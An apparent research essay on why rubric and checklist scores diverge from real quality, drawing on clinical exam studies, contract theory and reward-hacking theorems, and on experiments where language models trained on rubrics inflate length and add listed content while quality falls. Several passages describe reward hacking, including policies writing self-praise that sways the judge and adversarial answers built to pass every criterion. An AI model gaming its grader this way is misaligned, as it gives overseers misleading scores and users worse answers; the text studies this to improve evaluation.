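An output can pass every criterion and still be bad, most clearly when it contradicts itself. Suppose a reply gives the dose of a medicine in its second paragraph and again in its last, and each criterion applies to only one of these paragraphs. The medicine comes in two strengths, so a reply is good if it gives 2.5 ml both times or 5 ml both times. If both of those replies pass, a reply that gives 2.5 ml in the second paragraph and 5 ml in the last must also pass, because each of its paragraphs passed in one of the consistent replies.

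Criteria that compare two passages would catch a contradiction between them, but a report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs to compare. Even checking every pair can miss a contradiction among three claims. For example, an answer about a baby's fever might say "Every baby under three months with a fever needs a doctor today," "Your baby is ten weeks old" and "You can wait until Monday." Any two of these statements are compatible, but all three can't be true.

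Emphasis depends on order and prominence. If a reply about a child's fever has five sentences and each satisfies one criterion, a writer can arrange them in 120 ways, and every version gets the same verdicts. A parent in a hurry would be better served by the versions that begin with the advice on urgent care.

Proportion is how much space each point gets. An output passes the criterion for warning signs whether it gives them one line or three pages. A literature review can mention every important study and still mislead if it spends two pages on a minor survey and one sentence on the largest trial. Relevance depends on the reader as well as the text. An accurate, on-topic comparison of thermometers helps a parent who is shopping for one but not a parent whose baby has gone limp.

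Developers can write yes-or-no criteria for all these qualities, such as "No two statements contradict each other" or "The most urgent advice comes first." HealthBench includes a physician-written criterion that an emergency referral be brief and direct. But to apply such criteria, the judge has to read the whole output and weigh its parts against one another, which is the kind of judgment that splitting the grade into criteria was supposed to avoid. Training a model on the criteria can make it neglect these qualities more, but even without that training, an answer can pass every criterion and still lack them.

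### Checklists in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with broader judgments for decades. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, trainees move through stations and perform a task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner with a checklist records whether the trainee did each item. With a global rating scale, the examiner instead rates broad qualities, such as how smoothly the procedure went, and often overall competence. The scale still specifies what to look for, so it falls between a checklist and a purely holistic judgment.

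Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, with one to six years of training, at eight stations with models of surgical procedures. Two surgeons graded each resident at every station. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. The global ratings were more consistent across stations, with reliabilities of 0.89 and 0.85, against 0.79 for the checklists. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. The pattern was similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the results of the operations, a more direct measure of good work than seniority. Filling in a checklist first did not make the global ratings more reliable or valid.

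*Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* found that global ratings distinguished junior from senior residents and checklists did not, but it had only 20 participants. The best-known claim of this kind comes from psychiatry, where *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reported the result in its title. One common explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness. An experienced doctor who reaches the diagnosis with a few well-chosen questions loses points for skipping the others, even though good work did not require them.

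That result does not seem to hold for most clinical tasks. Wood and Pugh (2019) point out that the claim relies mainly on one study with two psychiatry stations. They analyzed 27 stations from examinations of internal medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not, while at 13 stations both rose equally. Checklists can therefore measure growing expertise, at least between the first and fourth years of residency.

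A rising average doesn't show that a high-scoring performance is safe. For *Comparing the use of global rating scale with checklists* (2011), Ma, Zalunardo and colleagues filmed 34 first-year residents inserting a central venous catheter (a tube that goes into a large vein) on a simulator. Two trained evaluators scored each video with a 10-item checklist, a 21-item checklist and a global rating scale. Thirteen residents were not competent to perform the procedure alone, according to the global rating. Eleven of them scored at least 80% on the checklists (the paper's table of pass marks implies 10). All 11 made serious errors. Five broke sterility, four let go of the guidewire, which can then slip into the patient's bloodstream, and two made more than six attempts to insert the needle.

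Checklist scores correlated with the evaluators' ratings of technical ability, at 0.49 for the short list and 0.43 for the long one. The correlations with safety ratings were slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Ma and colleagues conclude that neither list adequately captured safety errors. They cite a review in which 30% to 50% of procedural checklists did not cover infection control and safety.

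Yet the 21-item list does include "Maintain sterile technique" and "Never let go of the guidewire." A resident who failed one of these and passed everything else would score 20/21, or 95%. Except for the repeated attempts, which had no item of their own, the errors are therefore examples of compensation, where passes on other items make up for a failure.

None of the 13 incompetent residents passed all 21 items, so in this small sample everyone who passed every item was competent. But only 2 of the 21 competent residents did so. Lowering the pass mark to 90% would pass 16 of the competent residents, but also 6 of the incompetent ones. The paper's corresponding figure for the 10-item list can't be right, because it implies that a higher pass mark would pass more incompetent residents.

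This study measured competence by the two evaluators' overall judgments, which agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Some of the disputed residents may have been competent, although the errors Ma and colleagues list are serious by any standard.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Sadler discusses university work that students can do well in very different ways, such as essays, designs and field reports. He claims that even if teachers made no errors, grading criterion by criterion and grading the work as a whole would give different results for many students. His first reason is that any list of criteria short enough to use will miss important strengths or weaknesses in some essays. Published lists for grading essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but a collection he assembled from such lists had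 more than 50 and was still incomplete.

Sadler argues that a longer list would not solve the problem because criteria interact. Originality may be worth more in an essay that also has good evidence, and polished presentation is worth nothing if the essay doesn't address the question. Six criteria have 15 possible interactions between two of them and more than 40 between three or more. Thirty criteria have 435 between two alone. The more criteria a teacher divides the judgment into, the more work it takes to account for how they affect each other. Sadler also argues that experienced teachers recognize some qualities they cannot put into words, so no list can include them.

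He found signs of these problems in conversations with academics. Some essays struck them as brilliant without being outstanding on every criterion, while others did well on every criterion but seemed mediocre overall. Many teachers then changed the marks on individual criteria until the total matched the grade they thought the essay deserved. Sometimes a teacher could name the missing criterion, but using it would have been unfair to students who had received the list of criteria in advance.

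Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, object that several critics of rubrics rely on anecdotes and personal experience. The same objection applies to Sadler's conversations, since he doesn't report the frequency of the discrepancies. One mediocre essay that does well on every criterion in a list is still enough to show that the list doesn't guarantee a good essay. But whether teachers should abandon such lists depends on how often the discrepancies occur and how well teachers would grade without the lists. Unlike atomic criteria, most of Sadler's also allow degrees, so an essay can be strong on a criterion without being as strong as possible.

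### Agreement between graders

Defenders of explicit criteria reply that holistic judgments vary too much from one grader to another. Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021), in *Analytic or holistic?*, note that Swedish schools select students by their grades although agreement between teachers is low, so the selection may be unfair. Sadler accepts much of this criticism. He lists problems with holistic grading that researchers have documented since the 1920s, including fatigue, bias, growing leniency over a long session, and the influence of the previous essay on the next grade. But he adds that judgments on single criteria probably have some of the same problems.

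The catheter study supports the defenders. The two evaluators' total scores correlated at 0.88 on the short checklist and 0.89 on the long one, compared with 0.63 for overall ability. The last figure is a slightly different statistic, so the comparison is approximate. Agreement also depends on which criteria a list contains. In *Clinically discriminating checklists versus thoroughness checklists* (2014), 155 medical students took an examination with six cases and about 20 checklist items per case. Four clinicians picked out the items that helped distinguish between the possible diagnoses. The actors who played the patients recorded these items more accurately than the full lists, with a kappa of 0.84 compared with 0.75. These were the items that mattered most, so more important criteria are not always harder to judge.

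Other studies do not show the advantage. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* covered 144 trainees and found that the checklist was the least reliable of the formats tested. Checklist scores correlated with global performance at only 0.19, compared with 0.85 for a nine-item scale of broader competencies. The checklist's unreliability partly explains its low correlation, because a noisy score can't correlate strongly with anything.

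Adding up marks across criteria can also make graders appear to agree more than they do. Sadler observes that many different combinations of marks produce a middling total, so two teachers can give an essay the same grade while disagreeing about its argument, evidence and style. Even graders who agree on every criterion can both be wrong about the output. Two careful graders using the five-criterion fever rubric would both give full marks to the reply that tells the parent of a six-week-old to wait five days.

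### Rubric scores and overall judgments of model outputs

Zhou and Tan's comparison gives a rough idea of how well rubric scores match people's overall judgments when no one has trained the model on the rubric. In 25 of their 100 pairs, the preferred answer did not score higher than the other on directly written checklists. Gaps in the checklists may explain some of these cases, but so may errors by the judge, doubtful preferences, and the ties that yes-or-no scores often produce.

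Research on how people and models write criteria gives more direct evidence of gaps. *EVALAGENT* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) studied implicit criteria, which are requirements a user cares about but doesn't state. For example, a user who asks for help drafting an academic talk on coffee and research productivity probably wants a compelling opening, clear research questions and a takeaway, but doesn't mention them. The researchers had a language model search the web for expert advice on such tasks and turn it into criteria. They asked people to judge whether each criterion was obvious from the instruction and how useful it was, on a scale from 1 to 3.

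| Source of the criteria | Criteria per task | Share judged obvious | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the instruction into parts | 6 | 0.96 | 2.94 |
| Asking a model for many criteria and ranking them | 30 | 0.78 | 2.67 |
| Expert advice from the web | 22 | 0.58 | 2.46 |
| People | 9 | 0.73 | 2.69 |

Splitting an instruction produced criteria that people considered very useful but would almost always have thought of themselves. The web criteria were less obvious and, on average, somewhat less useful. Models' first responses often failed them, so a list without them would have missed real shortcomings. Web and model-written criteria together also covered more of the human-written criteria than the model-written ones did alone. Wadhwa and colleagues don't treat the human lists as a gold standard, because they also leave out implicit requirements.

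Even close agreement between rubric scores and overall judgments would be little evidence that passing every criterion makes an output good. In the catheter study, the correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was about 0.6, or about 0.8 after a correction for measurement error, yet most of the incompetent residents scored at least 80%. Language models rarely get full marks on a long rubric. If a model passed each of thirty criteria 60% of the time, close to Qwen3-235B's average on the RubricHub lists, and the criteria were independent, about one output in 4.5 million would pass them all. Real criteria are not independent, so full passes are more common, but a sample of ordinary outputs may still contain too few of them to test whether such outputs are good.

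Sadler proposes a more demanding test. People try to find or write outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion, which would show that some criterion isn't necessary. They also try to find or write work that does well on every criterion but is not of high quality, which would show that the criteria aren't jointly sufficient. To apply the second part to the fever rubric, a developer would ask physicians to write the worst reply they could that still passes every criterion, and other physicians would judge it without seeing the rubric. One dangerous reply would be enough to show that the criteria aren't sufficient. If the physicians found none, one could still exist, and a system that deliberately chose among passing replies might search more thoroughly than they did.

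## What optimization does to qualities that no criterion names

A developer who uses the fever rubric to compare finished models may never notice that it has no criterion for correct doses. Models that are better at recognizing when a baby needs a doctor also tend to give safer painkiller doses, so the rubric score remains a fair guide to dosing as long as both depend on the same skill. Training on the score can break that connection, because the model may learn to earn points in ways that don't require the skill or that leave less room for anything the rubric doesn't score.

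### Two attributes and one budget

Suppose an answer has two attributes, coverage of the topic ($a$) and care in checking each statement ($b$). Its quality $Q$ depends on both, but the reward $R$ counts only coverage:

$$Q=\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b},\qquad R=\sqrt{a},\qquad a+b=2.$$

The attributes share a budget of 2, which could represent the reader's attention or how much the model can do well in one answer. The square roots reflect diminishing returns, since the first warning sign in a reply helps a parent more than the twentieth.

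In the table, three untrained models differ only in budget size, and each splits its budget equally. The last row shows the middle model after training on the reward.

| Model | Budget | Coverage | Care | Reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Middle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Strong | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| Middle, trained | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

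Among the untrained models, quality is always twice the reward, so the reward ranks them perfectly even though it leaves out half of what matters. Training moves the middle model's whole budget to coverage. This raises its reward from 1 to 1.41, as high as the strong model's, but lowers its quality from 2 to 1.41, the same as the weak model's.

Most of the loss in quality comes late in training. Moving coverage from 1 to 1.25 raises the reward by 0.12 and lowers quality by 0.02, while the last step, from 1.75 to 2, raises the reward by 0.09 and lowers quality by 0.41. A developer who checked quality early in training would see almost no damage. If the model had started with too little coverage, say 0.5, quality would first rise from 1.93 to 2 and then fall to 1.41. Gao and colleagues measured the same pattern with learned reward models.

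The result depends on care and coverage competing for the same budget, and on both having diminishing returns. If training enlarged the budget without changing how it is split, omitting care from the criteria would remain harmless. If quality were simply $a+b$, moving some of the budget from care to coverage would not change it.

### Paying for measured tasks

Economists have studied the same problem in wages. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents expect teachers paid this way to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces at lower quality or wear out shared machines.

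In the main version of their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks. The burden of working depends only on the total effort, so more effort on one task makes effort on the others more burdensome. The employer sees noisy measures of some tasks and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. The worker does some work even without a bonus, because work becomes unpleasant only past some limit.

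One of their examples is a contractor who remodels a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful about details, and the job is worthless if the contractor takes no care at all. Any bonus for speed makes the contractor put all effort into speed. The best linear contract therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

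A more general version allows tasks to help each other. If the measured task has no measurement error and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

$$\alpha=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}.$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. $C_{12}$ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of additional effort on the other, and $C_{22}$ is how quickly the cost of additional effort on the unmeasured task rises with effort on that task. When the tasks compete, $C_{12}$ is positive and the bonus should be lower than $B_1$, possibly negative. When effort on one task makes the other easier, the bonus should be higher than $B_1$. By analogy, a rubric reward is easiest to justify when learning to meet the criteria also improves the qualities the rubric leaves out.

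The comparison is limited because a policy has no wage and no dislike of work. The nearest equivalent of a fixed wage is a constant reward, which gives every output an advantage of zero and leaves the model unchanged. The worker's unpaid effort corresponds to qualities the model already had, such as conciseness, which a rubric reward puts at risk. A constant reward avoids that risk but also gives up whatever the model could have learned from the rubric. The contractor's fixed wage is best because a careless job is worth nothing, whereas an answer can be useful without being concise.

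### Attributes missing from the reward

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing a reward function to writing a contract. In both cases, people have to turn what they want into terms that someone can apply, and they lose part of it in doing so. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study how much harm that loss can do. In their model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and a robot optimizes a reward based on only some of them. Limited resources prevent the robot from raising every attribute indefinitely. The person's utility rises whenever any attribute rises, and the reward rises whenever an attribute it includes does.

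Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to earn more reward. They point out that this need not be bad for the person, since the gains might outweigh the losses.

The second theorem gives the condition under which optimization eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Roughly, changing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. It is enough that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms, that raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and that the value gained per unit of resources shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

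In the two-attribute example, care can't fall below zero, so quality stops falling at 1.41. The damage an omission can do therefore depends on how bad the omitted quality can get. In a rubric for advice about a child's fever, omitting doses is more dangerous than omitting warmth, because a wrong dose could poison the child, while a lack of warmth would make the reply cold.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit rubrics poorly. It assumes that the robot can always earn more by raising a rewarded attribute, but a rubric score has a maximum. It also assumes that optimization continues forever, but developers stop training at some point. The maximum score offers little protection in practice, because policies usually finish training far below it.

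Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing an incomplete reward can help. If the reward includes the attributes that currently benefit the person most per unit of resources, and the robot wastes no resources, then small enough increases in the reward also increase the person's utility. This applies to the model that starts with too little coverage until its coverage and care are equal.

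### When a reward cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under each. Their main theorem concerns sets of policies that contain an open set, roughly meaning a region in which the policy's probabilities can vary slightly in every direction. If neither reward is constant across the set and the pair is unhackable, then for all policies in the set

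$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\iff J_2(\pi)<J_2(\pi').$$

The two rewards must rank all policies identically. The better-known short version, that one of the two rewards must be constant, omits this case.

The condition is stricter than it looks because policies can choose replies at random. Suppose there are three possible replies to the parent, and the rubric ranks them correctly.

| Policy | Average rubric score | Average quality |
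|---|---|---|
| Always the worst reply | 0 | 0 |
| Always the middle reply | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always the best reply | 1 | 1 |
| Best or worst reply, by coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Moving from the coin toss to the middle reply raises the rubric score but lowers quality. To prevent this, a rubric must match the relative differences in quality between replies as well as their order. The five-criterion fever rubric has only 14 possible scores, so true quality would also need exactly 14 levels, with the same relative spacing. By this definition, almost every rubric for long outputs is hackable. Even a jointly sufficient rubric can be hackable, because it guarantees only that outputs with full marks are good and may misrank the others. The theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

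The theorem does not apply to a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any such list, there is a non-constant reward that ranks the policies differently but can't be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition of this result by requiring that the points representing the policies' behavior not all lie on one line. Two points always lie on one line, so the result doesn't hold for two policies. In that case, a second reward can only agree with the first, reverse it or rate both policies equally, and none of these meets all the conditions in the original result. Even the corrected theorem proves only that some unhackable reward exists, so a given rubric may still be hackable.

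Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking." Their theorem doesn't show how large any loss would be. Under it, excellent answers with low rubric scores are evidence against a rubric, even though a policy trained for high scores is unlikely to produce them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive. It also argues that a fall in true reward is not really reward hacking if the measured reward was never a good proxy.

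The important comparison for a developer deciding whether to release a trained model may involve just two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee that compares only the optimal policy for a repaired reward with a reference policy. For rubrics, the corresponding question is whether the trained model is worse than the one it started from.

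### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

After the medical training run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three frontier models compare the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. Since the judges and the answers were the same, the reversal must come from what the judges had to assess.

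The paper's table of majority votes excludes ties and gives slightly different shares, 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of the table's 432 prompts, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it, while the reverse happened on 8.

When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. The table shows the average ratings on the medical prompts. The last column shows the change on HealthBench prompts.

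| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, all three judges rated the trained model higher only for completeness, and lower for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The two methods of judging conflicted less often on HealthBench prompts. The trained model won with the rubric but lost without it on 33% of prompts, compared with 70% in the main test.

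Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with the strong judge. A better judge therefore seems to prevent more than half of the loss in medicine and about four fifths in science, although each result comes from a single training run. Even in science with the strong judge, where the rating fell least, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained one.

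### Criteria that reward adding things

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining loss comes from the content of the rubrics. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts as presence-based, which an answer passes by including something, or absence-based, which it passes by avoiding an error or other fault. The table shows each type's share of the rubrics' weight and how much of that weight the answers earned before and after training.

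| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
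| Avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is free of false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fits neither type. The imbalance arises because someone writing criteria can list the facts and warnings that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer could mislead. HealthBench, whose criteria were written by physicians, has a smaller imbalance in the same direction, at 76.1% to 22.5%.

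The policy improved most on the criteria that take the least knowledge to meet. It met more than twice as many criteria for safety disclaimers, although the panel rated its answers slightly less safe overall. The share of criteria met rose by 23 percentage points for those that require mentioning a topic and by 12.5 points for those that require a specific statement. Even after training, the answers earned less than half of the available weight, so the policy was still far from the point where adding material would no longer raise its score.

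The rubrics test accuracy, even though a high share of their criteria are presence-based. Half the weight goes to specific statements, such as the reason blood becomes more diluted during pregnancy, and an answer that gets the fact wrong fails that criterion. But a rubric with only presence-based criteria doesn't penalize false statements about anything it doesn't list. A longer answer then has more chances to meet a criterion and loses no points for errors on unlisted topics.

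Answers to the medical prompts grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. To relate these changes to the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints and compared each quantity with its average for that prompt. Otherwise, differences in difficulty between prompts would hide the relationship, because answers to harder prompts tend to meet fewer criteria and contain more errors.

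| Correlation with | Presence-based criteria met | Absence-based criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false statements, but each claim was no more likely to be false. The judges' instructions based the factual correctness rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and gets a 5, while an answer with 50 claims has five errors and gets a 1. A patient who might act on any of the claims has reason to count errors this way, but the fall in the rating doesn't show that the model's individual claims had become less reliable.

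### How strong this evidence is

Mahmoud and colleagues say that their evidence is correlational. Length, claims and presence-based passes all rose during training, so they would correlate across checkpoints whether or not one caused another. They didn't test the explanation by training a second policy on the same prompts with a better balance of criteria.

The HealthBench results are a weaker test than they may appear. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects there are consistent with HealthBench's better balance of criteria. But the policy never trained on those criteria, and the judges didn't see them when they rated without a rubric, so the balance can't explain why those ratings fell less. A simpler explanation is that answers to HealthBench prompts grew by a factor of only 1.7, instead of 2.8.

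Judges without a rubric also have biases, including the susceptibility to style that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mentions. Their usual preference for longer answers would have favored the trained model, so it can't explain why that model lost. But the instructions favored shorter answers. They told the judge to rate conciseness before giving an overall score, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The judge therefore still used criteria, though not the task's own, much like examiners using global rating scales in clinical examinations.

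The reversal might have been smaller with a different prompt or judge, since the two judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagreed about science answers. No physicians compared the whole answers in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, so it is unclear how many of the preferences for the untrained model a physician would share. The growth in length is more certain because measuring it doesn't require a judge.

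### Omission or aggregation

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same kind of reversal but disputes the explanation. It says that Mahmoud and colleagues blamed under-specified rubrics, but that changing the aggregation alone affects the loss. If under-specified rubrics are the cause, adding the missing quality should help, and combining the existing criteria differently should achieve little. If summing the criteria is the cause, a new aggregation should help, while adding a criterion should do little because the policy can make up for failing it by meeting others.

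Three of the retraining experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are relevant here. Appropriateness in medicine had fallen by 28.1 points, and the last column shows how many of those points each experiment recovered.

| Change to the reward | Expected if the list is incomplete | Expected if the sum is at fault | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group the criteria, same wording | Little or nothing | A clear gain | 8.9 |
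| Keep the sum, add a criterion for a direct, relevant answer | A clear gain | Little | 8.2 |
| Keep the sum, revise the weights | Little or nothing | Some gain | −0.7 |

Neither explanation accounts for most of the loss by itself. The first result favors aggregation, and the second favors omission by almost the same amount. The third is ambiguous. It fits omission because a missing criterion has no weight to raise, but the revised weights also penalized needless tests, which partly filled a gap in the list, and that didn't help either.

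Missing criteria and underweighted criteria are also less separate problems than the dispute suggests. When a score is a weighted sum, a quality that no criterion names in effect has a weight of zero, which is the extreme case of too little weight. Giving it more weight requires adding a criterion for it. Grouping alone can't create an incentive for the quality, because it appears in none of the groups. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* accepts this point, which is why ProRubric adds its failure clauses.

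Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, although conciseness fell by far the most in the ratings that Mahmoud and colleagues collected. Adding material can displace other qualities, such as a clear decision about urgent care, and a length limit doesn't restore them.

The two explanations differ most clearly on answers that pass every criterion. If compensation is the whole problem, these answers have no failures to offset and should be good. If the list is incomplete, some of them will still be bad, and a policy under strong enough pressure will produce more of them. Current policies rarely pass everything, but developers could take the trained model's answers that judges reject without a rubric and check whether each one fails an important criterion. A better aggregation rule might catch the answers that do, while a rejected answer that passes every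 important criterion suggests that the list is missing something.

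## Changing the rubric to close its gaps

A developer can close a gap in a rubric by adding a criterion, such as one against unsafe doses, but someone has to notice the gap first. Researchers have tried to find gaps before or during training, and some have tried to make the criteria harder to exploit without changing them.

### Attacking a rubric before training

Sadler's test for a list of criteria was to look for work that meets all of them and still isn't good. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, have language models run this test and fix the gaps they find. Their method, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a model writes from the prompt alone. An attacker model writes an answer meant to pass every criterion but fail the task, and names the defect. One judge grades the answer on the criteria. If the answer passes them all, a second judge, which sees neither the criteria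 nor the scores, decides whether the defect is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. RubricArmor keeps the revision only if the answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer model agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds but ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks until the repair adds a check on the location.

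Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs, where one answer in each pair is better. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

| How the model wrote the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Repaired after describing possible defects, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Repaired after writing passing answers, without deliberate defects | 72.8% |
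| Revised after comparing strong answers | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Describing defects helped little without an actual answer that had them, possibly because some of the resulting rubric changes penalized valid answers. The gain did not come from longer rubrics, since the average rubric grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench, a benchmark where the better answer is the objectively correct one.

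On JudgeBench, the model's knowledge mattered more than whether it attacked its own rubric. RubricArmor reached 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in every role except judging the criteria, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.5% by writing rubrics from the prompt alone. An attacker without the correct answer can't reliably identify which passing answers are wrong.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on 2,000 user prompts and had GPT-4.1 compare whole answers without the rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with repaired rubrics, but only to 30.2% with unrepaired ones. This evidence comes from outside the rubric, though still from a language model. It covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether repair delays the decline that comes with longer training.

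### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Revising a rubric by comparing strong answers is the method that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Chasing the Tail*. They argue that a reward's mistakes matter most among the outputs it ranks highest. In their model, each output has a true quality between 0 and 1, spread evenly over what the untrained model writes. The reward is a function $f$ of that quality with the same even spread. Training maximizes the reward minus $\beta$ times a penalty for drifting from the untrained model, which multiplies the probability of an output with reward $u$ by a factor proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. If $q$ is an output's true quality, the average quality after training is then

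$$\frac{\int_0^1 q\,e^{f(q)/\beta}\,dq}{\int_0^1 e^{f(q)/\beta}\,dq}.$$

The exponential gives nearly all the weight to the outputs with the highest rewards. With $\beta=0.1$, a perfect reward leads to an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the reward's ranking of the worse half of outputs barely changes this average, but reversing its ranking of the better half lowers it to 0.60.

The theorem has limited application to missing criteria because it assumes that reward is a function of quality, and rubrics with gaps violate this assumption. Under it, two equally bad outputs must earn the same reward. A blank page and a complete reply with a dangerous dose may both be useless to a parent, but the fever rubric gives the blank page no marks and the reply full marks.

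Because a weak policy rarely writes excellent answers, Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. They scored these answers with the current rubric, gave the top two to GPT-4.1, and had it revise the rubric to capture the difference between them. Then they repeated this with the new rubric. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base after training. Win rates are against Qwen3-8B, the post-trained version of the same base model.

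| Training | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong answers | 35.9% | 25.8% | 30.0 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Revised with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Revised with four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Revised with four excellent pairs from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

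Better and more varied examples produced better rubrics, while the unrevised rubric did worse than plain imitation on both win rates. GPT-4.1 chose the winners by comparing whole answers, but it also wrote the rubrics. Zhang and colleagues did this deliberately, following Gao and colleagues in using one model as a stand-in for the true objective. The design isolates the effect of revision, but it can't show whether people would prefer the answers.

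Yang and colleagues used different models for the two roles, with Gemini writing the rubrics and GPT-4.1 comparing the answers. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revising rubrics this way raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.1 points over rubrics written from the prompt alone, but by only 1.7 points after the adjustment for length. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gain remained after the adjustment. Two excellent answers often differ because one contains something extra, so the method may add to the surplus of presence-based criteria.

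### Writing criteria during training

Some faults in a rubric appear only after a policy has trained on it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) cites policies that learned to praise their own answers with sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant." This praise often led the judge to grade the answer as relevant.

Rezaei and colleagues look for new faults each time a prompt comes up in training. The current policy and a control model, either the untrained policy or the policy from the previous step, each write eight answers. OpenAI's o3-mini compares them in pairs, finds differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns these into weighted criteria. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight criteria. The judge then grades the policy's answers on the old and new criteria together.

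A short result motivates the method. Suppose true quality is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria, some of which are missing from the rubric. Let $g_U$ be the direction in which training on true quality would move the policy's parameters, and $g_R$ the direction in which training on the rubric moves them. Then

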